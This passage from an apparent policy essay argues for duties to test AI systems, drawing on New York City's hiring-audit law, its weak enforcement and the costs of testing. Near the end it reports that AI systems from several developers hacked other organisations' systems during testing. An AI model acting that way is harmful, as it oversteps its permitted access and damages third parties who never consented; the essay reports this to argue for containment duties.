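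The framework is conceptual, and it clarifies the argument for testing without adding evidence for it. The claim that two systems with identical results can call for different decisions follows from the definition of confidence, which depends on the evidence as well as the results. The claim that organisations typically lack enough evidence is empirical, but the paper contains no survey to support it. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that they have not checked the framework against real decisions, and they leave to future research whether organisations that collect such evidence govern their systems better. They also do not explain how to combine evidence about safety with evidence about fairness, or what to do about people who manipulate the evidence.

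### New York City's hiring law

Hiring software provides more practical evidence. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) took effect in July 2023 and covers employers that rely heavily on software to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. On paper, the law avoids all three gaps described above, since it requires a test, specifies what to calculate and makes employers repeat the test while the tool is in use.

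The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the share of the group that the tool selects, divided by the highest such share for any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. For tools that score applicants, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

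The law also does not require proof that the tool predicts job performance. A program that gave every applicant a random score would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample, so its audit would show little disparity between groups. To find out whether the tool picks good employees, an employer would have to validate it, for instance by comparing applicants' scores with their later job performance.

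Early compliance with the law was hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers an employer that gives a tool's score more weight than any other factor, but may not cover one that gives the same tool's score less weight. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because outsiders who find no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

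The published results were nearly all favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level for some group. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits published up to early November 2024. In 53% of these, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The two figures are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. The larger set also allows a rough check on what share of unfavourable audits employers withheld. If they had published every favourable audit but only one in ten of the others, a published share of 53% would mean that about 92% of all the audited tools had a low ratio for some group. That seems high, so employers probably withheld fewer than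 nine in ten of the unfavourable audits.

The audits had serious faults. The law lets auditors use invented "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers that use the same tool can also pool their data, so an employer may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

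The most common problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and 25 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 are women and the tool rejects them, it has selected 45 of 125 women and the ratio falls to 0.72. If it selects them, the ratio rises to 1.12. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They consider this scenario unlikely, since applicants with missing data seldom all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the rest, the figure was 28%.

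### Who checks the tests

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In a December 2025 review, the State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

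The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. Applicants rejected by a tool may not know the tool exists, and a call about it would probably have gone to the wrong place. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better reviews of bias audits, but declined to create a process for finding violations other than through complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which benefits from stricter enforcement because it sells bias audits. The firm produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

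A testing duty can also weaken when a government keeps the law but cuts the staff who oversee the tests. In May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon office that oversees the operational testing of weapons, reducing it from 94 people to 46 and ending its contractor support. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year and described some of the office's work as redundant. The armed services still run the tests, but fewer people outside the services can now review the plans and results and report problems to Congress. Researchers can't tell from the staff numbers whether troops have received worse equipment. They would have to compare the defects that troops discovered in the field before and after the cuts.

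### Can good processes replace tests?

Good processes tend to produce good systems, which is the strongest objection to the premise about documents. A company that trains its staff, reviews its designs and investigates complaints probably writes better software than one that does none of this.

Finding out how strongly good management is linked to good products requires testing products from both well-run and badly run companies. Even a strong link would leave a buyer uncertain about a particular product. Suppose 90% of discharge assistants from certified companies, and 70% of those from other companies, would keep wrong doses below a hospital's limit. A hospital that bought from a certified company would still have a one in ten chance of getting a product that exceeds the limit, and it could not tell from the certificate whether its product was one of them.

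Good processes also usually include testing. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on verification and validation, so a company that follows it well does test its systems. A company that has done little testing can still have documents that look fine, as in the emotion-recognition study, where technical tests revealed a weakness that the paperwork had not. Good processes can make a good result more likely and a measured result easier to trust, but evidence of those processes cannot show how often a particular system fails.

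### Would companies test anyway?

Some developers will test even without a duty to do so. Frontier developers ran safety tests before any law required it, because they wanted to protect their reputations and find faults.

Rules from other fields can have the same effect. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has told the institutions it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. Schwab and colleagues classify this as guidance, but an expert who reviewed their findings pointed out that a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Another expert said Japanese companies treat ministry guidance as mandatory. The small number of binding provisions in the mapping therefore understates how much testing takes place.

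Existing rules leave gaps because they were written for other problems. A bank, for example, may have to report a data breach, a service failure or a suspicious payment. If a general-purpose model gives thousands of customers bad advice without causing any of these, the bank may have no duty to report it.

A company that fears being sued has a reason to find faults early, but also a reason not to create or publish evidence that a court could use against it. Under Local Law 144, the largest penalty is $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost an employer far more. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients to keep an unfavourable audit private and risk the penalty. A legislature could reduce this incentive by protecting employers who publish a bad result and fix the tool, though victims of discrimination might then find it harder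 to get compensation.

Companies may also test the wrong thing or in the wrong place. For example, tests of the Epic Sepsis Model elsewhere did not reproduce its developer's results.

More accurately, without a duty to test, overseers cannot count on anyone having the evidence or on being allowed to see it. This is enough to support the conclusion in sectors where no other rule requires a test. The argument is much weaker for medical devices and other products whose own laws already require evidence of performance.

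### When weak tests reassure people

A bad test can be worse than none if people trust it. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit based entirely on test data that labelled every result "clear" in green. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not report how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

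Khlaaf and Myers West see a similar danger in defence. They argue that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "red teaming" and "safety case" from safety engineering and given them looser meanings. A military buyer could then believe that a model had met the standards for a weapons system when it had met much weaker ones. They infer this risk from the changed definitions and do not present it as a measured effect on buyers.

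This objection does not refute any of the three premises, because none of them implies that every test is useful. It does show that lawmakers cannot assume a duty to test will improve oversight. Local Law 144 would probably do more harm than good if regulators stopped investigating discrimination at any employer that had published an audit. The city's guidance avoids this by stating that other employment laws still apply.

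Lawmakers can limit false reassurance by requiring disclosure of an audit's details along with its result. In the New York case, Gerchick and colleagues could calculate how much the missing data mattered only because the law requires auditors to report the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. If employers had only had to post the word "audited", outsiders could not have discovered the problem. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers also submit each audit to a public archive, with the tool's version number, and keep old audits available.

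### The costs and risks of testing

Testing takes money and skilled people, which is a greater burden for a small vendor than for a large one. A test is worth its cost if it is likely enough to change a decision and prevent a large enough loss. Suppose a test of the discharge assistant costs $30,000, and the hospital sees a 10% chance that the product is bad enough to reject. If using a bad product for a year would cost $500,000 in patient harm and compensation, a test that reliably identified bad products would save $50,000 on average. For software that suggests meeting times, a bad product might cost only $5,000, so at the same 10% chance the test would save $500 on average.

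These figures are invented, but they illustrate why imposing the same testing duty on every AI system would be wasteful. A framework can require more testing where a failure would do more harm, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems. Hospitals can also share the cost of verifying a product they all use.

Tests can also harm people who never agreed to take part. Taylor points to disclosures in summer 2026 that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations' systems during testing. Careless tests become more dangerous as models become more capable, so a duty to test such models should come with duties to contain them, to warn anyone affected quickly and to pay for damage. Skipping the tests would not make the models safer, because customers would then be the first to discover what they can do. Testing the discharge assistant carries little of this risk,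 because it can run on past records without sending a letter to anyone.
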